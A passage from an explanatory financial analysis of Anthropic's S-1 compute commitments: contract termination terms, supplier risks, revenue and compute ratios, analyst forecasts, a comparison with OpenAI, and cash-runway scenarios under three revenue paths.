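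These dates mean that Anthropic must pay only a fairly small part of the deal whatever happens. If either company gives notice as soon as it can, the last agreement would end between late May and late June 2027, depending on which day in March the fixed period expires. At the full rate of $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay between $12 billion and $22 billion from December 2026 until then. Even allowing for what it paid earlier in 2026, Anthropic could probably avoid paying $85 billion or more of the $120.5 billion.

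It is less clear whether the $895.4 billion total includes all of this. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the amended filing's table of obligations lists $29.2 billion for 2027. A full year of the SpaceX agreement at $3.1 billion a month would alone cost $37.2 billion, so the table cannot include the whole agreement.

The avoidable SpaceX payments don't seem to be in the $213.8 billion of conditional or terminable commitments either. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of that sum by the end of September 2027. If the sum included SpaceX payments for the months after the earliest exit, July to September alone would account for $9.3 billion. The filing also refers to "exercisable" termination rights, and in November neither company could yet give notice.

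The total most likely includes only the months that Anthropic can't cancel. But it also covers contracts signed after September 30, and Anthropic amended its SpaceX agreements in October, so it could include the full SpaceX amount. In that case, the $681.6 billion that looks firm is too high by $85 billion or more. Otherwise, Anthropic may spend that much on SpaceX in addition to the published total.

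The end date is uncertain too. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that payments at the stated rates would not total $120.5 billion until some time between late July and early December 2029, after the original end in May. Either the agreements now run longer, or Anthropic does not expect to spend the maximum.

SpaceX can also end its contract with Anthropic, which puts Anthropic at risk of losing capacity it needs. SpaceX could give notice in January and take back part of the capacity around April, months before Nscale's building is due to open. Cape Fear Advisors expect Anthropic to drop SpaceX before any other supplier, since it costs more per month than any other named contract and Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity. That is plausible if the new sites open on time, but delays may make Anthropic want to keep the SpaceX machines well beyond the first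 exit date.

### When a supplier is late

Several of Anthropic's suppliers still have to find money, sites or permits before they can deliver. On November 2, Anthropic added a risk factor warning that "contracted capacity may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered" if its partners' financing becomes unavailable or more expensive. The word "repriced" suggests that a signed contract may not always protect Anthropic from higher financing costs.

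Nscale has to use "best efforts" to obtain financing for Anthropic's capacity, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Such a promise usually requires a company to try hard, but not to succeed. If lenders turned Nscale down, it might fail to deliver without breaking that promise, which would make it harder for Anthropic to claim compensation. Nscale still had no committed financing in September.

Anthropic's commitment to Lambda falls by $34.9 billion if Lambda doesn't secure the lease for its data centre, and Lambda has already missed a deadline to do so. AMD's agreement depends on the companies meeting conditions on price, financing and capacity.

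A delay at Monarch should save Anthropic some rent at first, since a customer would not normally pay for machines it cannot yet use. The harm would come from having to find other machines. Nscale's contract is worth about $620 million a month, so a six-month delay would leave Anthropic without about $3.7 billion of planned compute. Rijo quotes Anthropic as saying that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter.

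Late delivery could help Anthropic if demand had weakened or newer chips had made the contract look expensive, because a missed condition might let it leave or negotiate a lower price. But suppliers are most likely to lose their financing when lenders become worried about AI data centres in general, so several projects could fail at once. Musk wrote in October that debt markets had almost closed to companies that rely on AI data centres for their revenue. His company sells compute to Anthropic and would benefit if its smaller rivals failed, so his claim is weak evidence about the market, but the risk he describes is plausible.

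Anthropic Direct adds a timing problem, because Anthropic leases the chips and the buildings separately. If one is ready before the other, Anthropic may have to pay rent on buildings or chips it can't use yet.

Little of this will affect Anthropic's payments soon, because about $209.5 billion of the $213.8 billion falls due after September 2027. The next year's payments, which Anthropic puts at $69.8 billion, are mostly for firmer commitments.

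### Terms that are still undisclosed

Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with its S-1, including the Broadcom chip lease and two office leases. Rijo's list of the exhibits includes financing agreements with Google and Amazon but none of the main cloud contracts, so outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's summary of the terms covering $276.2 billion of spending.

Large parts of the commercial agreements that Anthropic did file are blacked out, including prices for groups of chips and the amounts of capacity that trigger Amazon's financing. The regulator allows this if a company treats the information as private or confidential and considers it immaterial, meaning unimportant to a reasonable investor's decision. The redactions protect Anthropic and its suppliers in negotiations with others, but they make it hard to check how much Anthropic would have to pay if a project changed.

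It is unclear whether the right to leave the SpaceX agreement without a penalty survived the later changes. For Nscale, the main unknowns are the delivery deadlines, any compensation for delay, and how long Anthropic must wait before it can leave.

Some suppliers are missing from Anthropic's prospectus. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the prospectus with the filings of Anthropic's partners and identified 18 relationships, only four of which both sides named. The prospectus doesn't mention Akamai, an American cloud company to which Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion, although Akamai names Anthropic in its own filings.

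## How do the commitments compare with Anthropic's revenue?

Anthropic is due to pay $70.7 billion under its commitments in the 12 months from September 30, 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the pace of the third quarter, the latest reported. The payments then average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. For those payments to take the same share of revenue as compute did in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic would need about $244 billion of revenue a year, roughly three and a half times its third-quarter pace.

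### Revenue and operating results

Anthropic's revenue was about $386 million in 2024 and nearly $4.6 billion in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 alone it was $17.0 billion, up more than 1,100 per cent on a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026).

| Period | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About $386 million | – |
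| 2025 | Nearly $4.6 billion | Loss of $8.1 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | Loss of $1.7 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | Profit of $974 million |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | Loss of $567 million |

The 2025 loss figure comes from *高盛为Anthropic IPO强力背书* (鲍, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. The first-quarter figures are Rijo's first-half totals minus the second-quarter figures.

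Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third, measured against the quarter before. Quarterly revenue rose by $6.8 billion and then by $5.4 billion, which Cape Fear Advisors note was the first time on record that a quarter had added less than the one before it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown mainly to a period when Anthropic's models fared poorly against its rivals', and expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. Growth of 47 per cent a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue if it continued for a year.

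Anthropic attributes its third-quarter loss "primarily" to $5.0 billion of short-term compute and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme. The donation charges alone exceed the $1.5 billion swing from profit to loss. Without them, Anthropic would have made about $1.4 billion, or 8 per cent of revenue, the same margin as in the second quarter. The comparison is rough, because the second quarter may have had donation charges too, but the loss is only weak evidence that compute costs were growing faster than sales.

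Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.3 billion over the first nine months of 2026. 鲍 reports a profit of $4.1 billion when donations and pay in shares are left out. Neither figure includes the revaluation of notes that convert into shares, which caused most of the far larger net loss.

### Reported, annualised and run-rate revenue

Articles about Anthropic use several measures of annual revenue, which can differ by tens of billions of dollars. Reported revenue is what a company earned in a past period under accounting rules, such as Anthropic's $17.0 billion for the third quarter. Multiplying that quarter's revenue by four gives annualised revenue of $67.8 billion.

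Anthropic calculates run-rate revenue, its own measure, by multiplying the last 28 days of usage charges by 13 and adding a month of subscription charges multiplied by 12. The total was about $81 billion on October 31, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Anthropic cautions that this is not a forecast.

The run rate is higher than annualised revenue mainly because it is more recent. It rose by $10 billion in October, or about 14 per cent, which is close to the average monthly growth in the third quarter. This suggests that growth had stopped slowing, though one month is limited evidence.

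Run rates go out of date quickly. Verdict compared the Nscale deal in August with a run rate of $47 billion. That figure dates from late May, according to *Anthropic*, a note for the research firm PitchBook (Rolfes, 2026). Anthropic's annualised revenue for the quarter in which it signed the deal was 44 per cent higher.

Anthropic also counts the full price as revenue when a customer buys Claude through a cloud marketplace, and records the marketplace's cut as an expense. Part of its reported revenue therefore goes to the marketplaces and can't be spent on compute.

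### Why 13 times revenue is misleading

Anthropic's $900.9 billion of commitments is about 13 times its third-quarter annualised revenue, 11 times its October run rate and almost 200 times its 2025 revenue. These ratios compare one year's revenue with payments that run for more than 19 years, so they don't by themselves show that Anthropic can't afford the commitments.

About half of the money Anthropic has committed falls due by the end of 2030. Spreading the commitments evenly to the end of 2045 would give about $47 billion a year, well below current revenue, but that average understates the yearly payments due through 2030.

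The November 10 amendment gives the timing of the payments. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and that Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all of the rest falls between 2031 and 2045.

| Period | Payments | Length | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | 1 year | $70.7 billion |
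| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | 3.25 years | $117.2 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | 15 years | $30.0 billion |

The second row is $451.6 billion minus $70.7 billion, assuming the larger sum includes the smaller. The third row is the rest of the $900.9 billion.

The schedule had barely changed since the previous amendment, under which Anthropic would pay $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026). About three-quarters of the $5.5 billion that Anthropic added in November is therefore due before 2031.

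Actual payments will vary within these periods. They will probably rise between 2027 and 2030 as suppliers finish buildings and deliver chips. In the 2030s they should fall in steps as the chip leases end, followed by the minimum cloud spending commitments, leaving mostly rent and power by the 2040s.

Anthropic has yet to sign contracts for most of its later chips, so the drop after 2030 does not mean that it expects to need less compute.

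### The next 12 months

The $70.7 billion due by September 2027 is 104 per cent of annualised third-quarter revenue and 87 per cent of the October run rate. Current revenue could not cover that as well as salaries, marketplace fees and other costs, so Anthropic is counting on growth, cash it has raised, or both.

The revenue growth Anthropic needs depends on the share of revenue it can spend on compute. In the second quarter that share was 48 per cent, and at the same share, $70.7 billion of compute would require about $147 billion of revenue. Anthropic would reach that total over the 12 months if revenue grew by about a third every quarter, which is slower than the third quarter's 47 per cent growth but still very fast.

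Cape Fear Advisors make two estimates of the next year's revenue. If the third quarter's slowdown continues, revenue would be about $82 billion, and the payments due would take 86 per cent of it. At the slowest of the eight growth rates they measured from the prospectus, revenue would be $193 billion, and the payments would take 37 per cent. The $82 billion estimate now looks too low, because the run rate was $81 billion two days after Cape Fear published it, and revenue would have to stay almost flat from October onwards to match it.

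Anthropic also had $131 billion in cash before the share sale, according to Mowshowitz, and its first-half cash flow was positive $3.9 billion. That cash would cover the first 12 months of payments almost twice over, but only a little more than one year at the $117 billion average. It could therefore make up for a year or two of weak revenue, but the later payments depend on revenue.

Very little of Anthropic's future revenue is under contract. At the end of June, it had about $10.8 billion of remaining performance obligations, which is contracted revenue it has not yet earned. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute*, explains that about 80 per cent of first-half revenue came from business customers who pay for what they use. So little contracted revenue is normal for a company that sells this way and does not mean that customers are about to leave, but Anthropic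 has to cover its fixed payments mainly with sales it has yet to make.

### Does Anthropic earn two dollars for every dollar of compute?

According to Kahn, Anthropic says it makes more than two dollars of revenue for every dollar it spends on compute. Forlini gives the figures behind this for the second quarter, when Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute, or 48 per cent of its $11.6 billion revenue.

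The claim is barely true for that quarter and not true for the first half as a whole. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the half-year totals. Subtracting second-quarter compute from the first-half total leaves about $3.3 billion for the first quarter.

| Period | Revenue | Compute | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
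| First half of 2025 | $1.2 billion | $2.3 billion | $0.50 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.41 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.06 |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $8.9 billion | $1.82 |

The first-quarter figure agrees with Rolfes, who reported in June that compute had cost 71 cents per dollar of revenue. Rolfes projected 56 cents for the second quarter, but the actual figure was 48 cents. The trend over the year is more impressive than the two-dollar claim, since Anthropic went from earning half as much as it spent on compute to earning nearly twice as much.

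Rolfes also had good reason to distrust the second-quarter figures, since the full SpaceX fee applied only from July. An extra $200 million of compute spending would have pushed the second-quarter ratio below two dollars.

The third quarter was therefore a better test, and Anthropic seems more likely than not to have earned somewhat less than two dollars of revenue per dollar of compute. This is a guess without the quarter's full compute bill. Short-term compute alone cost $5.0 billion, or 29 per cent of revenue, so Anthropic would have had to spend less than $3.5 billion on all its other compute to stay above two dollars. It had spent $5.6 billion on compute in total the quarter before, some of it also short-term, and its multi-year contracts were growing.

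### Compute for customers and compute for research

Anthropic uses some of its compute to answer requests from paying customers, and that part grows with sales. Most of the rest goes to training new models and running experiments, which cost money long before a new model earns any. The two-dollar measure divides revenue by all of this compute, so it includes research that may bring in revenue later or not at all.

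Kahn tries to split spending for the first half of 2026 into $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for computing and infrastructure used in research and development. These can't both be compute costs, because they add up to $12.1 billion, while Anthropic's filing puts all compute and infrastructure at $8.9 billion. If they were, Anthropic would have earned only $1.35 of revenue per dollar of compute. Since it spent $5.6 billion in the second quarter, it would also have spent $6.5 billion in the first, when revenue was only $4.7 billion.

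The $9.7 billion is probably Anthropic's whole research and development expense, including researchers' pay. If $2.4 billion is the correct total cost of serving customers, at most about 27 per cent of the $8.9 billion went on serving them. At least $6.5 billion then went on research and other uses, such as compute for free users, which a company may record outside the cost of serving customers.

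On these figures, Anthropic earned almost seven dollars for every dollar it spent serving paying customers. Rolfes expected a much lower margin on sales, about 44 per cent in the second quarter, but treated all compute as a cost of serving customers. The split between research and serving customers matters for the commitments because, if money were short, Anthropic could move machines from research to paying customers, provided it had enough demand to use them. It would still owe the minimum payments, and cutting research could reduce later sales if its models fell behind.

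### How much revenue would the payments require?

From October 2027 to the end of 2030, Anthropic is due to pay an average of $117 billion a year for compute. If compute's share of revenue were 48 per cent, as it was in the second quarter, that would correspond to revenue of about $244 billion a year ($117 billion divided by 0.48).

| Compute as a share of revenue | Revenue per year | Basis for the share |
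|---|---|---|
| One third | $352 billion | Three dollars of revenue per dollar of compute |
| 48 per cent | $244 billion | Second quarter of 2026 |
| 55 per cent | $213 billion | First half of 2026 |
| 57 per cent | $206 billion | Operating break-even at the second quarter's other costs |
| 71 per cent | $165 billion | First quarter of 2026 |
| 100 per cent | $117 billion | All revenue spent on compute |

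The 57 per cent comes from the second-quarter accounts. Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion, spent $5.6 billion on compute and made a profit of just under $1 billion, so its other costs were about $5.0 billion, or 43 per cent of revenue. If other costs stayed at 43 per cent, compute could take up to 57 per cent of revenue before Anthropic made an operating loss. If other costs grow more slowly than revenue, as they may well do, Anthropic could break even on less than $206 billion.

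Revenue averaging $244 billion a year over this period would be 3.6 times the third-quarter annualised figure. To reach that level by May 2029, the middle of the period, Anthropic would have to grow by between 50 and 60 per cent a year. That is far slower than it grew in 2026, but very few companies of this size have grown so fast for so long.

For simplicity, the calculation treats payments as equal to the compute expense in the accounts, although interest and the timing of leases will make the two differ. It also assumes that Anthropic pays what it has signed for and rents no other compute.

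Actual spending could easily be higher. If the published total leaves out the SpaceX months that Anthropic can cancel, and Anthropic keeps the machines anyway, the average would rise to about $140 billion a year and the matching revenue to about $290 billion. The extra Google capacity from 2028 could add more.

If Anthropic ended up owing none of the $209.5 billion in conditional or terminable payments due after September 2027, and those payments were spread over the years in the same way as the rest, the average would drop to about $88 billion and the matching revenue to about $183 billion. But Anthropic would also have less capacity to sell.

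Nscale's contract averages $7.5 billion a year, about 11 per cent of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue. But the machines won't start running until late 2027, so later revenue is a fairer comparison. The payments would be about 4 per cent of the revenue that Anthropic reportedly forecasts for 2028. If compute took 48 per cent of revenue, the Monarch building would correspond to about $15.6 billion of sales a year, a little less than Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

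### What the company and analysts expect

Anthropic forecast 2028 revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say* (2026). This is below $244 billion, but 2028 comes early in the period. If revenue were $195 billion in 2028 and grew by 25 per cent in each of the next two years, it would average about $248 billion from 2028 to 2030. The forecast is therefore roughly in line with the signed payments, with only a small margin. The forecast dates from August or earlier, and Anthropic has signed large contracts since then, so the company may now expect more revenue.

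Analysts at the investment bank Goldman Sachs expect far more. They forecast revenue of $52 billion for 2026, $136 billion for 2027 and $442 billion for 2029 (Stenlund, 2026, *Goldman Sachs enorma prognos*). For 2030 they expect about $685 billion, including $586 billion from business customers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue*). Even if revenue did not grow in 2028, these figures would give an average of about $421 billion a year from 2028 to 2030.

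Goldman's analysts also expect spending on compute to reach nearly $400 billion a year by 2030, or about 58 per cent of revenue. Anthropic has signed for an average of only $117 billion a year up to then. To earn the revenue Goldman expects, it would have to buy much more compute, and the $900.9 billion would be only part of its compute costs. The revenue forecast therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic could pay its commitments almost twice over.

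Goldman also expects Anthropic to lose money until 2029. 鲍 reports a forecast operating loss of $40.4 billion in 2027, the worst year. Free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, would be minus $65.7 billion in 2027 and would not be positive for a full year until 2030, when it would reach $33.6 billion. On this forecast, Anthropic would need outside money through the years when its payments are rising, even if sales grow enormously.

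Goldman helped to lead the share sale, which gave it an interest in a high forecast, and its analysts presented these figures to investors orally. Their forecast of $52 billion for 2026 is not optimistic, though. It leaves $18.8 billion for the fourth quarter, less than the roughly $20 billion that the October run rate would bring in without further growth. The forecasts for later years are doubtful, because revenue would have to grow by 55 per cent in 2030 from a base of $442 billion.

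Rolfes set out a wider range in June. Revenue in 2030 is $150 billion to $200 billion in the pessimistic case, $250 billion to $350 billion in the middle case and $400 billion to $500 billion in the optimistic case. In the pessimistic case, payments at the $117 billion average would take between 59 and 78 per cent of 2030 revenue, and a larger share in the years before, when revenue would be smaller. Anthropic would then probably lose money on its operations unless it cut its other costs sharply. In the middle case, the share falls to between 33 and 47 per cent in 2030, which looks affordable, but Anthropic could still make losses in 2028 and 2029.

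Rolfes's scenarios predate the third quarter and many of Anthropic's current contracts. They are still useful because they were not built to fit the payments. They suggest that Anthropic can afford its signed commitments if its growth is middling by analysts' standards, but not if it is poor.

### OpenAI's commitments and revenue

OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, has committed to spend about as much on compute with less revenue. Using the same method for both companies, AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion of signed compute contracts for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The signed contracts therefore come to nearly 15 times OpenAI's annualised revenue and about 8 times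 Anthropic's October run rate.

These ratios have the same flaw as the 13 times above, so payments up to 2030 are a better comparison. CFi.CN's *OpenAI营收不及预期 AI全产业链遭重挫* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute commitments through 2030 at $750 billion, or 15 times its annualised revenue. Anthropic's commitments over about the same period are $451.6 billion, or between five and six times its annualised revenue. On these figures, OpenAI's revenue would have to grow far more than Anthropic's to cover its commitments. But OpenAI's revenue was not growing in the autumn, and the company ended November nearly 20 per cent below its own projections for the quarter.

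OpenAI's figures are less certain because it has not published a prospectus. Most of its contracts on AIStockWire's ledger have no disclosed cancellation terms, so OpenAI may be able to leave more of its contracts than Anthropic can. Press reports also mix signed contracts with plans. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) describes a July presentation to investors in which planned compute spending rose from about $600 billion to $856 billion. That figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's $900.9 billion, which is a total of signed contracts.

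## Why sign years ahead, and what happens if revenue falls short?

Anthropic signs years ahead because a new data centre takes one to two years to build, and other companies would take the capacity if it waited to see how much it needed. It must then pay most of what it committed, regardless of how many customers it has. If revenue stayed at its October 2026 level while the compute bill rose to $117 billion a year, the cash Anthropic held before its share sale would run out in about 22 months.

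### Buying ahead of demand

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's thinking at The New York Times' DealBook Summit in December 2025. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025), he described a "real dilemma" because data centres can take years to set up and nobody knows how quickly AI will create economic value.

According to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*, a newsletter report from the conference, Anthropic expected to end 2025 with revenue running at $8 billion to $10 billion a year. Amodei didn't know whether that figure would be $20 billion or $50 billion at the end of 2026, a range he called the "cone of uncertainty". But Anthropic already had to decide how much compute to have in 2027. Too little would send customers to competitors, and too much could bankrupt the company.

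Amodei's answer was to buy an amount of compute that Anthropic could pay for "even in the 10th percentile scenario", meaning a result he would expect to beat nine times out of ten. He admitted that a worse result was possible. He also said that the company's room for error depends on its profit margins, since a company with wide margins can lose more revenue before it stops covering its costs.

The contracts that followed show the lead times. Anthropic signed with Google and Broadcom in April 2026 for capacity that starts to arrive in 2027, and with Nscale in August for machines due late that year. Competition is the other reason to sign early. Forlini quotes the S-1's description of the market for compute as "intensely competitive", with some of the world's richest technology companies among the buyers. Capacity can change hands quickly. For example, Anthropic's building at Monarch is part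 of a campus that Microsoft had planned to fill.

Amodei returned to the subject in February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and stood at about $10 billion. Two more years at that rate would take it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. If Anthropic ordered $1 trillion a year of compute to match and revenue came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, no hedge on earth could save the company from bankruptcy. Fivefold annual growth would bring revenue to only $250 billion, a quarter of the compute bill.

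Anthropic therefore bought less compute than it would need for tenfold growth, and accepted that it might have to turn customers away. Amodei said that things "would have to go pretty badly" before the company was in financial trouble.

He made both statements before Anthropic signed most of its current contracts. In November 2026 EconoTimes repeated the 10th percentile rule alongside the new total of $900.9 billion, but its source for the rule was the DealBook interview from a year earlier. Anthropic may still follow the rule, but there is no public sign that it has tested the larger total against that rule.

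At DealBook, Amodei also warned that a company could overextend itself if its deals required it to make $200 billion a year by 2027 or 2028. Anthropic would now need revenue of about $206 billion a year to break even on its payments from October 2027 to the end of 2030, if its other costs take the same share of revenue as in the second quarter of 2026. The comparison is a little harsh, because Anthropic starts from much higher revenue than any AI developer had in 2025. But if the rule still holds, Anthropic must either think $206 billion a year is nearly certain or, as seems more likely, plan to cover a bad result from its cash.

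### The cost of buying too little

Demand in 2026 was well above the range Amodei had given. By the end of October, revenue was running at about $81 billion a year, against his upper figure of $50 billion. A company that buys only the compute it could afford in a bad year will run short when demand is this high, and Anthropic rented more at short notice. It spent $5.0 billion on this in the third quarter, or 29 per cent of its revenue.

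The passage that Rijo quotes from the amended prospectus does not give the percentage premium for short-term compute over multi-year contracts. If the premium was 25 per cent, the capacity that Anthropic bought for $5.0 billion would have cost $4.0 billion under multi-year contracts, so Anthropic paid $1.0 billion extra. At 50 per cent the extra cost was about $1.7 billion, and at 100 per cent it was $2.5 billion. Anthropic's operating loss for the quarter was $567 million, so if the premium was above about 13 per cent, it would have made an operating profit at multi-year contract prices.

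Much of the $5.0 billion probably went to SpaceX, whose original agreement alone cost $1.25 billion a month, or $3.75 billion over the quarter. That assumes Anthropic counts the agreement as short-term, which would make sense given how soon either company can leave it.

Even if Anthropic paid a 100 per cent premium for the right to leave its contracts, the premium would cost about $10 billion a year at the third quarter's rate of spending. If revenue stopped growing, the annual gap between Anthropic's bills and its income could be seven times as large. On these figures, the right to leave is worth paying for, because renting extra machines at a high price would cost much less than committing to too many.

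However, this works only while somebody has machines to rent. Anthropic had admitted earlier in the year that demand was straining its service, and nobody has published an estimate of the sales it lost. A shortage also takes machines away from research, which could leave the next model behind its rivals. The third quarter is therefore good evidence for signing long contracts to cover demand that Anthropic is fairly sure of, but much weaker evidence that $900.9 billion is the right amount.

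### Customers can leave sooner than Anthropic can

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use. Kahn reports from the S-1 that many of their contracts let them use less or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic can't do the same with its largest suppliers. It states in the S-1 that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for its commitments, but it also predicts that revenue growth will slow.

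At the end of June 2026, customers had contracted for $10.8 billion of future purchases. That is only 15 per cent of what Anthropic must pay in the 12 months from September 30, and some of those purchases may be for later years.

Anthropic has been trying to narrow the gap by offering customers lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum and no right to cancel. These contracts work much like Anthropic's own agreements with Google and Amazon, so they are the most direct protection against a fall in demand, but they reduce what Anthropic earns on each sale. Anthropic had few of them by June, when all its contracted future revenue came to less than its second-quarter sales.

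Customer retention looks much stronger. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900 per cent, according to Rijo, which means that existing customers, as a group, were paying about nine times as much as a year earlier. Total third-quarter revenue was about 12 times what it was a year earlier. If the two measures cover similar customers and periods, roughly three-quarters of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers it already had in 2025.

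That is strong evidence that customers find Claude useful, but they haven't promised to keep paying. A customer that has multiplied its spending by nine in a year could halve it and still spend more than four times what it did before. Net retention also combines customers who leave with customers who grow, so growth in a few very large accounts can offset many departures.

The number of customers is more reassuring. More than 11,900 each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over 12 months, and about 250 of them spent more than $10 million. That many businesses are unlikely to leave at once for unrelated reasons. The danger is something that affects all of them, such as a recession or a better model from a rival.

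### How much room the margins leave

Amodei gave Patel a simplified example of how margins protect an AI company. The company pays $100 billion a year for compute and uses half of it to serve customers, who bring in $150 billion of revenue. The other half goes to training. The company makes a profit of $50 billion and would still break even if revenue fell by a third.

The example counts only compute costs. Anthropic's accounts for the second quarter of 2026, its best quarter so far, show much less room for revenue to fall. Revenue could have been about 15 per cent lower before Anthropic made an operating loss, if its non-compute costs had fallen in proportion. If those costs had not fallen at all, revenue could have been only about 8 per cent lower.

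In Amodei's example, the company takes compute from research to serve customers when demand is higher than expected, which raises profits, and gives research the spare compute when demand is lower, in which case profits fall. Anthropic could move a lot of compute to customers if demand were high. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, assumed in a rough calculation that Anthropic's machines would be busy 60 per cent of the time in 2026 and that half of this work would be for customers, so only 30 per cent of capacity would earn money.

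Moving machines from serving customers to research helps much less with the bills. Researchers could use them, and better models might bring in revenue later, but Anthropic has to pay its suppliers in the meantime. Its main protection against a shortfall that lasts more than a few months is therefore its cash.

### Three revenue paths

Before the share sale, Anthropic still had about $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised from investors, according to Mowshowitz. How long that money would last depends on how far revenue falls short.

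The table shows three revenue paths over three years, each starting with the $131 billion unspent. It assumes a fixed compute bill of $117 billion a year from October 2027, the average of the signed payments up to the end of 2030. It also assumes that Anthropic's other costs take 43 per cent of revenue, as they did in the second quarter of 2026, leaving 57 per cent for compute.

| Path | Revenue in years 1, 2 and 3 | Available for compute | Gap to the $117 billion bill | How long $131 billion lasts |
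|---|---|---|---|---|
| On forecast | $195 billion, $244 billion, $305 billion | $111 billion, $139 billion, $174 billion | $6 billion in year 1, then none | It does not run out |
| Slow | $120 billion, $138 billion, $159 billion | $68 billion, $79 billion, $90 billion | $49 billion, $38 billion, $27 billion | All three years, with about $17.5 billion left |
| Stalled | $81 billion every year | $46 billion every year | $71 billion every year | About 22 months |

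The first path starts from Anthropic's reported forecast for 2028 and grows by 25 per cent a year. The second grows by 15 per cent a year and ends near the bottom of Rolfes's pessimistic range for 2030. In the third, revenue stays at the run rate of October 2026.

On the slow path, Anthropic would barely survive. It would lose money for three years, but its signed payments fall sharply after 2030, and by September 2030 it would have only a few months of the heaviest bills left to pay. It would then need to buy new chips with very little cash. On the stalled path, Anthropic would run out of money in the summer of 2029 unless it found more or got out of some contracts.

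Both of the weaker paths look better than they are because the calculation starts in October 2027 and leaves out cash used in the year before. With revenue of $81 billion in those 12 months, Anthropic would already have used about $24 billion of its cash, and the rest would last only 18 months. On the slow path, revenue of $100 billion in the same 12 months would leave a gap of about $14 billion, so less than $4 billion would remain at the end of the third year.

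The 43 per cent figure for other costs is also rough. It includes some expenses that use no cash, such as pay in shares, which makes the gap look too large. But salaries do not fall automatically when sales fall short, so the true share could be higher in a slump.

On the stalled path, the $81 billion from the share sale would make Anthropic's money last about 14 months longer. If Anthropic didn't have to make any of the conditional or terminable payments due after September 2027, its average bill would drop to about $88 billion a year, and $131 billion would last a little over three years. Anthropic can't simply choose this, though, because many of those payments depend on whether its suppliers find financing or meet other conditions.

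Google and Amazon have agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $35 billion of further financing. Amazon's part arrives as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity. Zinner explains that Google's part depends partly on revenue targets and that Google can defer the money if Anthropic misses them. Weak sales could therefore delay Google's money when it would be most useful.

Reselling spare capacity could bring in some cash. If Anthropic rented out a quarter of its capacity at half the price it pays, it would recover about $15 billion a year, and the $131 billion would last 28 months instead of 22. It is unclear whether its contracts allow this. There is a precedent in SpaceX, which develops its own AI models but rents machines to Anthropic that it could have used itself.

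The price would depend on why Anthropic had spare machines. If its customers had moved to a rival, that rival would need compute and might pay well for it. If demand for AI had fallen everywhere, many companies would be trying to rent out machines at once.

Anthropic can also choose which machines to leave idle. It has built software that moves work between the four families of chips it uses, according to Forlini. In a downturn, it could keep using the capacity it has to pay for anyway and give notice to cancel the rest, probably starting with SpaceX.

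### What could cause a shortfall

Businesses may decide that AI isn't worth what they pay for it. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported in June that companies were starting to question their bills. The consulting firm Bain had surveyed nearly 1,000 of them and concluded that "the value didn't arrive". Even Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called worries about cost the fairest criticism of AI so far. But Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 per cent in the quarter after that article, so customers kept spending whether or not they found the value. The survey is a better guide to what might happen in a recession, when companies look for bills to cut.

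Revenue can also fall short even when usage is growing. Anthropic charges business customers by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. Kahn notes that Anthropic warns in its S-1 that it may have to cut token prices. If prices fell by 30 per cent, customers would have to use 43 per cent more tokens for revenue to stay the same.

22V Research expects token prices to fall but thinks Anthropic's margins could still grow, because new chips produce many more tokens from the same amount of power. This is plausible for capacity with the newest chips, such as the Nscale building, but less so for older machines rented at fixed prices. At DealBook, Amodei said that faster and cheaper chips can arrive within a year of the last ones, according to TechDefused, and he suggested that some companies were too optimistic about how long their chips would stay valuable.

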